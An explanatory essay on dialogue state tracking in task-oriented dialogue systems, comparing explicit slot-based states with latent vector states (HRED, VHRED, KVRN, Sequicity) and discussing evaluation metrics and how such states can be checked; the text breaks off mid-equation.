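# Latent and explicit dialogue states: can we check what a neural dialogue system thinks the user wants?

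## What is a dialogue state, and what does it take to check one?

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with a person in ordinary language. Task-oriented systems help the user get something done, such as finding a restaurant or booking a train. Open-ended systems, which many papers call non-task-oriented, only have to give fluent and engaging replies. Jin, Lei and colleagues (2018), in *Explicit State Tracking with Semi-Supervision for Neural Dialogue Generation*, acknowledge that the two types are hard to separate and use the practical rule that a system is task-oriented if it consults a database.

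People who use a dialogue system rarely give all their requirements in one message. They add conditions, ask side questions and change their minds, so the system needs a record of what the user currently wants, called the dialogue state or belief state. An explicit state consists of words or symbols that a person can read. A latent state exists only as numbers inside a neural network, and critics argue that nobody can check it. Whether an explicit state is much easier to check depends on what one means by checking.

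### Slots, searches and placeholders

Explicit states usually consist of slots, which are named fields that take values. For example, the food slot might take the value Italian. *A Network-based End-to-End Trainable Task-oriented Dialogue System* (Wen, Vandyke and colleagues, 2016) describes an early neural system for finding restaurants in Cambridge, England, and uses terms that are still standard. Users fill informable slots to narrow the search, which in this system were food, price range and area. Requestable slots hold details that users may ask for once the system has proposed a restaurant, such as its address or phone number. A component called the tracker works out the state at each turn.

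An informable slot can also hold one of two special values. *The Second Dialog State Tracking Challenge* (Henderson, Thomson and Williams, 2014), which gives the rules for a public contest between trackers, uses "none" to mean that the user has not yet given a valid value and "dontcare" to mean that the user has no preference. A system may reasonably ask about an area slot that holds "none", but it will annoy people if it asks about one that holds "dontcare".

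Take a user who asks for Italian food, adds on the second turn that it should be cheap, asks on the third for the phone number of the restaurant that the system has proposed, and on the fourth decides to have French food instead. (The first three steps adapt a sample dialogue from Lei, Jin and colleagues, in *Sequicity*, a system that writes its state as a short span of text.) The correct states are these:

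| After turn | Food | Price range | Area | Requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Italian | none | none | nothing |
| 2 | Italian | cheap | none | nothing |
| 3 | Italian | cheap | none | phone number |
| 4 | French | cheap | none | nothing |

The last row depends on two conventions. The first is that constraints carry over between turns until the user changes or withdraws them, so French replaces Italian and cheap stays. The second is that requests don't carry over. *Towards Scalable Multi-Domain Conversational Agents* (Rastogi, Zang and colleagues, 2019) counts only the slots that the user asks about in the current utterance, and the trackers of Wen and colleagues also drop requests after each turn. A human clerk would probably guess that this user will want the French restaurant's number too, but the standard label leaves it out.

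Users often change their minds in this kind of data. Henderson and colleagues found that users changed a constraint in around 40% of the contest's dialogues, nearly always the food. The organisers caused some of these changes by sometimes asking callers to find restaurants that did not exist and requiring them to look for an alternative.

Once it has a state, the system can search. The tracker that Wen and colleagues designed gives a probability to every possible value of every slot, and the database query takes the likeliest value for each informable slot:

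$$q_t = \bigcup_{s \in S_I} \{\arg\max_v \, p_s^t(v)\}$$

Here $S_I$ is the set of informable slots and $p_s^t(v)$ is the probability, at turn $t$, that the user wants value $v$ for slot $s$. After turn 2 the query is for cheap Italian restaurants. The system then marks each of the 99 restaurants in its database as a match or not, picks one match at random, and passes a coarse count of the matches to the part that composes the reply. The count is useful because the system should ask a further question if there are several matches, but apologize and suggest something else if there are none.

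The network writes a template with placeholders for details such as names and phone numbers. Ordinary code then fills in a template like "NAME_SLOT is a cheap restaurant" from the database row. In *An End-to-End Trainable Neural Network Model with Belief Tracking...* (2017), for instance, a food placeholder becomes "italian" and a name placeholder becomes "prezzo". The network therefore doesn't have to learn 99 phone numbers. But if the state is wrong, the system can still produce a fluent reply that describes the wrong restaurant accurately in every detail.

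Systems built on large language models can follow much the same order. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) describes a model that reads the conversation history $H_t$, writes a state $S_t$, receives database results $D_t$, chooses an action $A_t$ (to recommend a restaurant, say, or to ask for the area) and then composes the response $R_t$. Since the database lookup involves no guesswork, the model has three things to learn:

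$$p(S_t \mid H_t)\; p(A_t \mid H_t, S_t, D_t)\; p(R_t \mid H_t, S_t, D_t, A_t)$$

The history $H_t$ appears in all three terms, so the model can compose its reply directly from the conversation, regardless of what it has written in the state.

### Encoders, hidden vectors and attention

A neural network first turns each word into a list of numbers called an embedding. An encoder reads the embeddings in order. After each word it computes another list, the hidden vector, from that word's embedding and the previous hidden vector, so the vector $h_i$ carries information about word $i$ and the words before it. A decoder then writes the output one word at a time. Attention lets the decoder draw on the whole input. At each step the network scores every $h_i$ for its relevance to the next word, converts the scores into weights $a_i$ that add up to 1, and uses the weighted sum $\sum_i a_i h_i$. If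 the next word should be a cuisine, a well-trained network might put most of the weight on the vector for "Italian". (The transformers behind today's language models don't read word by word, and compute their hidden vectors through many rounds of attention.) *Key-Value Retrieval Networks for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Eric, Krishnan and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that relies on such vectors alone, each 200 numbers long, with no tracker and no slots. If its replies suit the user, the information about what the user wants must be somewhere in those numbers, since the system has no separate field for it.

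### Readable, correct, used

Checking a dialogue state can mean testing whether a person can understand it, whether it matches what the user wants, or whether the system acts on it.

A dialogue state is readable if someone can look at it and tell what it records. A state can be text and still be unreadable. *Towards Fair Evaluation of Dialogue State Tracking* (Dey, Kummara and Desarkar, 2022) includes a hotel booking for four people and two nights, with a rating of zero stars. Without the field names, this becomes "4; 2; 0", and a reader can't tell which number is the guests and which is the nights. "Italian; cheap" is still readable without field names because the words themselves show which is the cuisine and which is the price range.

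Now suppose that after turn 4 the state still holds Italian and cheap. Anyone can read the state, and the system uses it to query for a restaurant and returns an Italian one. But the state is incorrect, so the user gets the wrong restaurant. A correct value has to match what the user means, even if the wording differs. In a sample dialogue from *Slot Attention with Value Normalization for Multi-Domain Dialogue State Tracking* (Wang, Guo and Zhu, 2020), the user asks for a "high end" restaurant and the correct value is expensive. We can't directly observe what the user wants, so in practice a correct state is one that agrees with a label, and labels follow conventions. Henderson and colleagues had a second labelling scheme, meant to test whether a tracker could anticipate the user. In that scheme, a slot's correct value is the next one the user will settle on, so the price range is already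 cheap at turn 1, before the user has mentioned money.

A state can also be readable and correct but have no effect on the reply. For example, the state could hold French and cheap after turn 4 while the reply recommends an Italian place, because the network composed the reply from the conversation history, where Italian food came up first. The sample dialogue in Lei and colleagues contains a small, accidental example. After the second turn, the state holds Italian and cheap, but the reply offers a cheap restaurant serving "western food". The dialogue is an illustration, not the output of a running system, and Italian food is arguably western, but a user who had asked for Italian couldn't tell from the reply whether the restaurant serves it.

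A system's reply can agree with its written state even if the system doesn't use that state, because the network could have derived both from the conversation independently. Testing whether the system uses its state requires an intervention. In an edit test, researchers change French to Chinese in the written state and check whether the query or the reply changes to match. In a bottleneck test, they hide the conversation history from the later stages, so those stages have only the written state to work from.

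The first problem with checking a latent state is that people can't read it. If the network of Eric and colleagues recommended a cheap French restaurant after turn 4, presumably its vectors would hold the right information and the reply would depend on it. But the recommendation could also be a lucky guess, and a person looking at 200 unlabelled numbers could not tell the difference.

### Dialogues with the answers attached

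To score correctness on any scale, researchers need conversations that come with the right state at every turn. Four collections recur in this literature.

CamRest676 contains 676 typed conversations about finding a restaurant in Cambridge. Wen and colleagues collected them by the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which one paid worker plays the user and another, the wizard, plays the system. The wizard had to enter the user's wishes in a form before searching the database, and the completed forms became the labels. *Paraphrase Augmented Task-Oriented Dialog Generation* (2020) reports an average of 4.06 turns per conversation, so the four-turn restaurant example is about the usual length.

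KVRET, which Eric and colleagues published with their system, contains 3,031 conversations with an in-car assistant about appointments, weather and navigation. Each conversation comes with its own database, typically of six or seven rows.

*MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018) is much larger, with 10,438 conversations between a tourist and a clerk across seven domains, such as hotels, trains and taxis. A single conversation can cover up to five domains. The labels contain errors, and several teams have issued corrected versions. Of these, 2.1 is the most widely used and 2.4 the most stable, according to *A Zero-Shot Open-Vocabulary Pipeline for Dialogue Understanding* (2024).

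The Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset (SGD) of Rastogi and colleagues covers 45 services, such as bus companies and banks, and has over 16,000 conversations in its training set alone. Different services use different names for slots that mean the same thing. The tracker receives a written description of each service's slots, and the test set includes services that are not in the training set.

### Two scores, computed on the example

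Joint goal accuracy is the share of turns at which the whole predicted state is right. If $B_t$ is the correct state at turn $t$, $B'_t$ the predicted one and $T$ the number of turns, then

$$\text{joint goal accuracy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[B'_t = B_t]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. "Goal" here normally covers the constraints only; Henderson and colleagues scored requests separately, and so did Rastogi and colleagues, who also gave partial credit for near matches on slots with open-ended values such as names.

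Entity match rate is the share of dialogues in which the system ends up with the right constraints for the item the user wants. Wen and colleagues checked whether the restaurant selected at the end matched the task they had given the user. Jin and colleagues instead checked the constraints when the last placeholder appeared in the system's replies.

Suppose tracker A gets the first three turns right but misses the switch to French on the fourth. Its joint goal accuracy is 3 out of 4 (75%), and its entity match is 0. Tracker B misses "cheap" on turns 2 and 3 but picks it up on turn 4, as a tracker that rereads the whole conversation might. Its joint goal accuracy is 2 out of 4 (50%), and its entity match is 1. A user who wanted a cheap French dinner would prefer tracker B, even though its joint goal accuracy is lower.

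Small scoring rules can change these numbers considerably. If there were a fifth turn in which the user only says thank you, both trackers would score 3 out of 5. Jin and colleagues leave such turns out, which restores A's lead. Their placeholder rule can also give an odd result. If the system had responded to the switch to French by asking about the area, and the conversation had stopped there, the last placeholder would be the phone number in the third reply, when Italian was still correct. Read literally, the rule would then pass tracker A.

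Entity match rate doesn't measure whether the system answers the user's requests. When Wen and colleagues removed the trackers for requestable slots, their system still found the right restaurant in about 90% of dialogues, but it both found the restaurant and answered all the user's questions in only 31%.

Joint goal accuracy penalizes early mistakes heavily, because the state accumulates and an early mistake tends to stay in it. In a six-turn MultiWOZ conversation from Dey and colleagues, the tracker's state is wrong from the third turn to the end, so it scores 33%, even though it makes no new mistake on two of the later turns. *Mismatch between Multi-turn Dialogue and its Evaluation Metric in Dialogue State Tracking* (2022) reports the same pattern across the MultiWOZ 2.1 test set, where 642 of 999 dialogues ended with a wrong state and the first error was usually near the beginning.

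Slot accuracy, usually reported alongside joint goal accuracy, scores each slot separately and errs in the opposite direction, overstating how well a tracker does. The conversation that scores 33% on joint goal accuracy scores 94% on slot accuracy. Dey and colleagues calculate that a tracker that predicts nothing gets about 81% on MultiWOZ 2.1, because most slots are empty at any given moment. Of the two metrics, they prefer joint goal accuracy, with reservations. When they asked 11 people to judge how well a tracker had followed the user through 100 conversations, the correlation between its joint goal accuracy and those judgments was only 0.33.

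Joint goal accuracy also requires a predicted state to compare with the label. The system of Eric and colleagues has no tracker, so Jin and colleagues could not report its joint goal accuracy and used entity match rate instead.

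## Why is a state held in vectors hard to check against what the user asked for?

When Eric and colleagues collected their in-car conversations, they asked the workers who played the car assistant to record the slots and values that had come up so far. These labels could have been used to check the system's state, but the system held that state in vectors and produced no slots and values to compare with them. Several well-known neural dialogue systems from 2015 to 2018 have the same gap, which Jin and colleagues treat as a fault of the whole approach. How serious it is depends on what these systems store and how they use it.

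### How the latent designs store a conversation

The hierarchical recurrent encoder-decoder (HRED) reads a conversation at two levels. Serban, Sordoni and colleagues (2015), in *Building End-To-End Dialogue Systems Using Generative Hierarchical Neural Network Models*, adapted it from a model that predicted a person's next web search. The encoder's hidden vector after the last word of utterance $m$, written $u_m$, represents that utterance. A second network reads these utterance vectors in order and updates a context vector:

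$$c_m = f(c_{m-1}, u_m)$$

A decoder then generates the next utterance from $c_m$, which the paper describes as "the continuous-valued state of the dialogue system". The decoder receives information about earlier utterances only through this vector. If HRED handled the four-turn restaurant example, $c_m$ after the last request would have to encode "French" and "cheap" in some form.

HRED's replies were often dull. Some of its sample answers to Twitter conversations consist of the word "something" and a row of exclamation marks. Serban, Sordoni and colleagues (2016), in *A Hierarchical Latent Variable Encoder-Decoder Model for Generating Dialogues*, blame the fact that all of HRED's randomness enters when it picks individual words, which favours getting the next word right over planning a whole utterance. Their version, VHRED, first draws a random vector $z_n$ and then writes utterance $\mathbf{w}_n$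 from it:

$$z_n \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(\mathbf{w}_{<n}),\, \Sigma(\mathbf{w}_{<n})\big), \qquad P(\mathbf{w}_n \mid z_n, \mathbf{w}_{<n}) = \prod_m P(w_{n,m} \mid z_n, \mathbf{w}_{<n}, w_{n,<m})$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_{<n}$ is the conversation so far, and a small network computes the mean $\mu$ and the spread $\Sigma$ from the context vector. During training, $z_n$ comes from another network that is also given the real reply. A penalty pulls the two networks' distributions together, so the first network learns to predict the kind of reply from the conversation history alone. Models trained this way are called variational.

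$z_n$ is probably not a dialogue state, because two runs on the same history will draw different vectors even though the user has asked for the same thing both times. Serban and colleagues (2016) compare it to a decision about the topic or sentiment of the next sentence. If VHRED records what the user wants, it more likely does so in the context vector it inherits from HRED. The reply also may not depend on $z_n$. During training, the team hid a quarter of the words the decoder would normally see and phased in the penalty over the first 60,000 to 75,000 batches, and they credit these measures with getting the model to use $z_n$.

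The hierarchical variational memory network (HVMN), from Chen, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Variational Memory Network for Dialogue Generation*, adds a memory module to this family. A memory in this sense is a set of vectors that the network can write to and read from. A close relative shows how such a memory can feed the random vector. In the model that Le, Tran and colleagues (2018) propose in *Variational Memory Encoder-Decoder*, each read from the memory supplies one component of the distribution of $z$:

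$$p(z_t) = \sum_k \pi_k \, p_k(z_t)$$

where $p_k$ comes from the $k$-th read and the weights $\pi_k$ add up to 1. The word "memory" may suggest a notebook, but each entry is another list of unlabelled numbers.

None of these three systems consults a database. The key-value retrieval network (KVRN) of Eric and colleagues does. It splits each database row into triples such as (dinner, time, 8pm) and makes a key $k_j$ by adding the embeddings of the first two parts. Whenever the decoder is about to write a word, a small network scores every key against the decoder's current vector $\tilde h_t$:

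$$u_j^t = r^\top \tanh\big(W_2 \tanh(W_1 [k_j, \tilde h_t])\big), \qquad o_t = U[\tilde h_t, \tilde h'_t] + \bar v^{\,t}$$

In these equations $r$, $W_1$, $W_2$ and $U$ are learned weights, and $\tilde h'_t$ is the attention-weighted sum of the encoder's vectors. The vector $\bar v^{\,t}$ holds the score $u_j^t$ in the position of database value $j$ and zero in the position of every ordinary word. The system therefore scores the dinner time alongside words like "the" when it chooses the next word of the reply, and it never issues a query. Its record of what the user wants is spread across the encoder's vectors, one for each word. Five utterances of average length in this dataset contain 45 words, so their vectors hold 9,000 numbers in total.

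Wen, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Sequence-to-Sequence Learning for Task-oriented Dialogue with Dialogue State Representation*, come closest to a conventional tracker. (This is a different team from the one behind the Cambridge restaurant system.) They condense the conversation into a fixed number of vectors, one for each column of the database. For navigation the columns are name, type, address, distance and traffic. The vector for column $k$ is a weighted sum of the encoder's vectors $h_t$, with learned weights $w_k$ deciding which words count:

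$$u_k = \sum_t a_k(t)\, h_t, \qquad a_k(t) = \frac{\exp(w_k^\top h_t)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(w_k^\top h_{t'})}$$

To search, the system turns every cell of the database into a vector $c_{j,k}$ (row $j$, column $k$), multiplies it with the matching state vector, and adds up the results along the row:

$$s_j = \sum_k c_{j,k} \cdot u_k, \qquad p_j = \frac{\exp(s_j)}{\sum_{j'} \exp(s_{j'})}$$

The decoder can then copy a name or an address from row $j$ with probability proportional to $p_j$. The state is the same size after ten turns as after one. It has a place for each slot, but that place holds 200 numbers instead of a value.

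### What designers gained by leaving out the labels

None of these systems needs anyone to annotate what the user wants. Serban and colleagues (2015) object that most deployed systems were confined to narrow domains because they relied on hand-crafted features, and on either a large annotated corpus or many people willing to talk to an unfinished program. In open-ended conversation, it isn't clear what the slots would be. VHRED's Twitter training set contains almost 750,000 conversations, and an annotator would have to decide which constraints to extract from messages such as "what's poppin in toronto homie".

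Another attraction was end-to-end training. A neural network learns by measuring how a small change in each weight would affect the error in its output. A database query that uses only the most likely value for each slot interrupts this process. If a small change raises the probability of French from 0.30 to 0.31 while Italian stays at 0.60, the query is still for Italian and the reply doesn't change. The error in the reply therefore can't show how to improve the tracker, which needs its own labels. In KVRN and in the system of Wen, Liu and colleagues, a slightly different vector gives slightly different scores for every database entry, so training can use the error in the reply to adjust the weights back to the encoder.

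Wen, Liu and colleagues found that their system overfitted when it learned from replies alone, so in place of labels they also rewarded it for choosing database rows whose values appear in the earlier conversation or in the correct reply. This rule is easy to apply, but it can reward an outdated state. If we applied it to the user who switches from Italian to French, the Italian restaurant's row would match on four values (food, price, name and phone number), and the French restaurant's row would match on three (food, price and the name in the correct reply). The system would get a higher reward for choosing the restaurant that the user has just given up. Conversations about navigation and weather are short, so this may seldom have mattered in their data.

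### The argument that nobody can verify a latent state

Jin and colleagues make their case in a few sentences. They call latent vectors and memories unexplainable, say that this makes it "challenging to verify the effectiveness of dialogue state tracking", and add that such vectors fail to distinguish concepts with similar representations, such as product names. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs roughly as follows:

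1. A dialogue state is correct if it matches a label, and labels consist of symbols, such as food = French.
2. A latent state consists of coordinates whose meaning nobody has fixed, so there is nothing to compare with the label.
3. Similar items get similar vectors, so a latent state can confuse one product with another.
4. When a reply is wrong, nobody can tell whether the state was wrong or a later step went wrong.
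5. Therefore nobody can verify that a system with a latent state is tracking what the user wants.

Jin and colleagues only imply the point about locating faults. Madan, Raghu and colleagues are more explicit in *Unsupervised Learning of Interpretable Dialog Models*. They write that with a continuous context vector, it is hard to interpret what the system has understood or why it gave a particular response, and there is no way to control its responses.

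The claim about product names implies that latent states are often wrong. This doesn't fit well with the other premises, which imply that we can't find out whether a latent state is wrong. Anyone who knows that a vector has confused two products has already checked it in some way, presumably by looking at the system's replies. It is better to treat the claim as a separate criticism, which the critics need to support with evidence.

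### The same behaviour from different numbers

We can use a network that stores its state in two numbers to show that coordinates have no fixed meaning. Suppose the next layer multiplies the state $h$ by a matrix $W$ to get scores for Italian and French, and that $W$ is the identity matrix, which leaves the two numbers unchanged. A user who wants Italian food produces the state $(0.6, 0.2)$, so Italian scores 0.6 and French 0.2.

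Now change the basis of the state with a matrix $M$, and undo the change in the next layer:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad h' = Mh, \qquad W' = WM^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The scores stay the same, because $W'h' = WM^{-1}Mh = Wh$. The states look quite different:

| User wants | State in the original network | State in the altered network | Scores for Italian and French in both |
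|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | (0.6, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.6 and 0.2 |
| French | (0.2, 0.6) | (0.8, −0.4) | 0.2 and 0.6 |

Suppose someone has learned from the original network that a high first number means the user wants Italian food. In the altered network, the first number is 0.8 for both users, so this person would conclude that both want Italian food. Testing the replies could not reveal that the networks differ, because they always give the same scores.

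If only linear maps write and read the vector, $M$ can be any invertible matrix. Real networks contain such vectors. Serban and colleagues (2015) describe a common way of storing word embeddings as a product of two smaller matrices, $I = XE$. Since $XE = (XM^{-1})(ME)$, every word's entry in $E$ could change without affecting the output.

A recurrent network's hidden vector allows less freedom. In the basic version that the same paper gives, the network updates the vector and scores each possible next word $v$ like this:

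$$h_n = \tanh(Hh_{n-1} + I_{w_n}), \qquad \text{score}(v) = O_v^\top h_n$$

The tanh function squeezes each coordinate separately into the range between −1 and 1. The matrix $M$ from the example would turn a state of $(0.9, 0.8)$ into one that starts with 1.7, which tanh cannot produce. But we can still reorder the coordinates, and since $\tanh(-x) = -\tanh(x)$, we can also flip their signs. If a matrix $A$ does only these two things, then $A\tanh(x) = \tanh(Ax)$, and replacing $H$, $I_w$ and $O_v$ with $AHA^{-1}$, $AI_w$ and $AO_v$ gives a network that behaves identically but has the hidden vector $Ah_n$ instead of $h_n$. The more elaborate recurrent units in HRED and KVRN allow the same changes, because their gates only scale each coordinate up or down. A vector of 200 numbers therefore has $2^{200} \times 200!$ equivalent arrangements, more than $10^{435}$. Training starts from random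 weights, and nothing in it favors one arrangement over another.

A particular trained network can be read because its weights stay fixed after training, even though coordinates mean nothing apart from the weights that process them and no codebook could work for every network. In the altered network, the sign of the second number tells the two users apart perfectly, and anyone with a few labelled conversations could discover this. Probes use the same idea. They are small classifiers that predict slot values from a network's vectors. One could also test the effect of editing the vector, since changing 0.4 to −0.4 makes the network score French above Italian. Probes already existed in 2018, but Jin and colleagues didn't train one on any of the latent systems they compared.

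Written states depend on conventions too. A designer could rename the food slot "slot 7" and the value French "value 12", and the system would work just as well. But people choose these names before training begins, and training penalizes the model for using any others. Nothing in the training of HRED or KVRN ties the coordinates of a vector to meanings chosen in advance.

### What researchers measured instead

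Jin and colleagues tested systems on the in-car conversations. The Cambridge restaurant system, which has trackers, got the whole state right at 75.0% of turns (joint goal accuracy) and ended up with the right constraints in 71.6% of dialogues (entity match rate). They report no joint goal accuracy for KVRN, and its entity match rate was 45.9%. On the Cambridge restaurant conversations, KVRN has no valid result for either measure.

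The 45.9% is hard to interpret. KVRN's vectors may have misrepresented what the drivers wanted in more than half of the conversations. Or the vectors may usually have been right, and the failures may have come from scoring the database keys wrongly or from the decoder not writing a placeholder, which also counts as a failure under the rules that Jin and colleagues used. For the Cambridge system, joint goal accuracy gives at least an idea of how many failures come from errors in the state.

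Eric and colleagues acknowledged the problem. They wrote that slot-tracking accuracy was perhaps the more informative measure, but their system has no provision for it "by design", so they reported entity F1 instead. This score compares the names, times and addresses in the system's reply with those in a human assistant's reply at the same point, and penalizes both missing and superfluous ones. KVRN scored 48.0. A second group of people who wrote replies to the same conversations scored only 60.7, presumably because two helpful assistants often mention different details. Entity F1 therefore can't be read as the percentage of the time that the system understood the user.

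Human judgments complicate the picture further. Eric and colleagues compared KVRN with a rule-based system that keeps an explicit state, searches the database with it and fills in template replies. KVRN has the higher entity F1, 48.0 against 43.8. But when people rated the two systems' replies to 80 test conversations on a scale from 1 to 5, the rule-based system got 3.96 for correctness and KVRN 3.70. Without a state to look at, one can't tell whether KVRN understood the drivers less well or expressed itself less accurately. (In live chats, which Eric and colleagues consider more realistic, KVRN came out slightly ahead on fluency, cooperativeness and humanlikeness, but they didn't ask about correctness there.)

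Scores based on replies also vary with the set-up. When Wen, Liu and colleagues ran KVRN on the navigation conversations with different preprocessing and stricter matching of names, its entity F1 was 29.5, compared with 41.3 in the original paper. They also had three experts rate replies for correctness, and all three gave the same score to only 41% of them. Labels for dialogue states also contain errors, but they give research groups the same thing to compare.

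### Do vectors confuse similar products?

This charge has a plausible mechanism. In the recurrent network above, a word's score is the dot product of its output embedding $O_v$ and the hidden vector $h$, so the scores of two products $a$ and $b$ differ by $(O_a - O_b)^\top h$. If training has left the two embeddings only 0.1 apart and $h$ has length 2, the scores differ by at most 0.2. The right product is then at most $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$ times as likely as the wrong one, so in a choice between the two, the network picks the right one at most 55% of the time. If the embeddings are 1 apart, this limit rises to 88%.

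Similar vectors are thus a risk, but they are not inevitable. Even if each of 200 coordinates could only be positive or negative, there would be about $10^{60}$ combinations. Whether a network keeps two products apart depends on whether distinguishing them helps it fit its training data. Some early systems could not learn such distinctions because the relevant words were removed from their data. For HRED's film-script data, Serban and colleagues (2015) replaced all personal names and numbers with placeholders and all but the 10,000 most frequent words with a single "unknown" symbol, so a rare product name would have been lost before the text was turned into vectors.

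Jin and colleagues' evidence doesn't settle whether holding the state in vectors makes a system confuse similar products. They compared three latent systems, HRED, VHRED and HVMN, with their own model, which writes its state in words. The test used customer-service conversations from the online retailer JD.com, where confusing two products would be a real problem. Their model narrowly beats the best latent system on two of three measures, scoring 0.585 against 0.576 for VHRED on the first and 0.607 against 0.596 for HVMN on the second. On the third, HRED and HVMN score higher, with 0.406 and 0.405 against 0.392. More importantly, all three measures compare the embeddings of the words in the system's reply with those in the human reply. If similar products have similar embeddings, as the charge assumes, a reply that names the wrong product will score nearly as well as one that names the right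 product.

KVRN is a clearer case. A calendar in Eric and colleagues' paper has three optometrist appointments, at 10am with the driver's sister, at 7pm with Jeff and at 4pm with Alex, and the driver wants to know about the one with Alex. KVRN builds each key from the event's name and the type of information, so all three times have the same key and always get the same score. Even if the encoder's vectors record perfectly that the driver said "Alex", 4pm can't score higher than the other two times. Eric and colleagues leave the handling of joint attributes to future work. The row scores of Wen, Liu and colleagues would avoid this tie, because the cell that contains "Alex" adds its own term to its row's total, but they tested their system only on navigation and weather.

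This failure is a matter of principle, but it comes from how KVRN labels its database entries, not from its latent state. Discrete states can merge similar things too. The system of Madan and colleagues sorts each turn into one of a limited number of numbered states. It put "turn off the lights" and "turn off the wipers" in the same state, so a user who asked for either got the reply about the lights. Because the states were discrete, the team could see the merged state and split it. They point out that nobody can edit HRED this way.

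Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) make a similar criticism of recurrent models in general. They write that a model that summarizes the history in its last hidden vector can't distinguish dialogues that are similar in composition. This applies more to HRED, which compresses each utterance into a single vector, than to KVRN, whose decoder can attend to the vector of every word.

### Finding the fault behind a wrong reply

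Wen, Liu and colleagues print a conversation in which a driver asks what gas stations there are. A plain neural network with attention replies that there is a Chevron 4 miles away, but the database lists it as 5 miles away. When the driver asks for the address, the network gives the address of a Safeway, which isn't in the database excerpt.

With an explicit state, we would first check what the system had recorded. If the record contains "gas station", the tracker worked and the fault is in a later component. The plain network could have given the second reply because it had lost track of the gas station, or it could have kept track and still written a common phrase from its training data. The distance is easier to explain, but only because we know the network's design. A network of this type has no access to the database, so any distance it gives is a guess.

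Researchers can get some of the same information by removing components. Without attention to the database, the entity F1 of KVRN falls from 48.0 to 30.0, and without attention to the conversation it falls to 40.9. In the navigation system of Wen, Liu and colleagues, removing the ability to copy from the database lowers the score by 15.6 points. These experiments show which parts matter on average over a test set, but not why one particular driver got the address of a Safeway.

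For single replies, the system of Wen, Liu and colleagues is easier to inspect than Jin and colleagues' argument suggests, because its probabilities $p_j$ over database rows have a known meaning. If a reply names the wrong gas station although the right row has the highest probability, the fault is in the decoder. If the wrong row has the highest probability, the fault is in the state vectors or the matching. A person can narrow down the fault this way without interpreting a vector, so the claim that faults can't be located is too strong for this design. It holds better for HRED, which has nothing a person could interpret between the context vector and the words of the reply.

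Telling a bad state from bad matching is harder. The same paper includes a picture of the attention weights $a_k(t)$, which measure how much each word of a driver's request contributes to each state vector. The words "pizza restaurant" contribute strongly to the vectors for name and type, which seems sensible. The words "4 miles" contribute strongly to the vector for address, and the paper also counts this as a correct match, although the database has a separate column for distance.

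That could be a slip in the text or a real error in the state, or the system could be right in a way the picture doesn't show. The encoder's vector at "4 miles" also carries information about the words before it, so the address vector may have picked up something useful there. Training only requires the total for each row to be right, and if the name and type already single out one restaurant, the address vector can contain almost anything without changing the result. Attention weights show which words a vector draws on, but not what it contains. Finding that out would require training a probe on the address vector, or changing the vector and checking whether the system picks a different row.

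## How does a system write its state as a span of text?

If a system outputs its state in words, people can read what it has recorded without probing a vector. Trackers already did this before 2018, but they chose each value from a fixed list. Later systems write the state as a short text, largely because the fixed lists caused so much trouble.

### Choosing each value from a list

The Cambridge restaurant system of Wen and colleagues has ten trackers, three for informable slots and seven for requestable ones. The tracker for an informable slot gives every value $v$ on its list $V_s$ a score $g_v$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

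$$p_v = \frac{\exp(g_v)}{\exp(g_\emptyset) + \sum_{v' \in V_s} \exp(g_{v'})}$$

Here $g_\emptyset$ is a learned score for "none". The previous turn's probabilities feed into the new scores, so the food tracker can keep the probability of Italian high while the user talks about prices. If a user asks for Eritrean food and Eritrean isn't on the list, no $p_v$ exists for it, and all the probability goes to other cuisines or to "none", however clearly the user spoke.

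The system also has to spot the values in the user's sentence. Before the tracker reads a sentence, Wen and colleagues replace every cuisine with the same generic token (delexicalization), so that a pattern learned from "Italian food" also works for "French food". This reduces the training data needed, but someone has to list the words that count as a mention of each value. In *Neural Belief Tracker*, Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) tested a tracker of this kind on typed restaurant conversations. Adding a hand-made dictionary of 38 rephrasings raised its joint goal accuracy from 70.8% to 83.7%.

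Their own tracker needs no dictionary. It takes one slot-value pair at a time and decides, for example, whether the user has just asked for Italian food. Because it compares word embeddings rather than the words themselves, "inexpensive" can count as evidence for "cheap". It scored 84.4%, about the same as the tracker with the dictionary.

The tracker's score depended on its embeddings. Embeddings learned from which words occur together tend to place "north" near "south" and "expensive" near "inexpensive". One version of the tracker scored 80.1% with these, 81.2% with random vectors, and 84.2% with embeddings adjusted to reflect similarity of meaning. So similar vectors may cause confusion even in a system whose state is fully explicit, not only in the latent states criticized for confusing similar products.

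To carry values from turn to turn, the Neural Belief Tracker uses a hand-written rule:

$$P_t(v) = 0.55\, p_t(v) + 0.45\, P_{t-1}(v)$$

where $p_t(v)$ is the probability that the user expressed $v$ on turn $t$. The tracker accepts the likeliest value that reaches 0.5. (If none does, it presumably keeps its earlier choice.) When the user in the restaurant example switches to French on turn 4, French gets up to 0.55. Italian, which the user last mentioned on turn 1, has sunk to $0.55 \times 0.45^3 \approx 0.05$. The margin is narrow, since a first mention only counts if $p_t(v)$ is at least 0.91. Mrkšić and Vulić (2018), in *Fully Statistical Neural Belief Tracking*, describe retuning this rule for each new domain as expensive, and replace it with a learned one.

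The tracker still needs a list of candidate pairs, and it has separate weights for each slot. *Large-Scale Multi-Domain Belief Tracking with Knowledge Sharing* (2018) calls training each slot separately a serious obstacle to covering many domains. Classifiers can also be slow to train. When Lei and colleagues trained the Cambridge restaurant system on the in-car conversations (KVRET), training took 285.5 minutes, 256.2 of them for the trackers.

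### Sequicity's two stages

In Sequicity, Lei and colleagues replaced the classifiers with a decoder that writes the state word by word. The resulting belief span has two fields, each enclosed in tags. The information field contains the values of informable slots, such as "Italian ; cheap". The requested field contains the names of the slots the user is asking about, such as "phone".

On turn $t$ the system reads its previous span $B_{t-1}$, its previous reply $R_{t-1}$ and the user's new utterance $U_t$, and nothing older. It then produces a new span and a reply in two stages:

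$$B_t = \text{seq2seq}(B_{t-1}R_{t-1}U_t \mid 0, 0) \qquad \text{(4a)}$$

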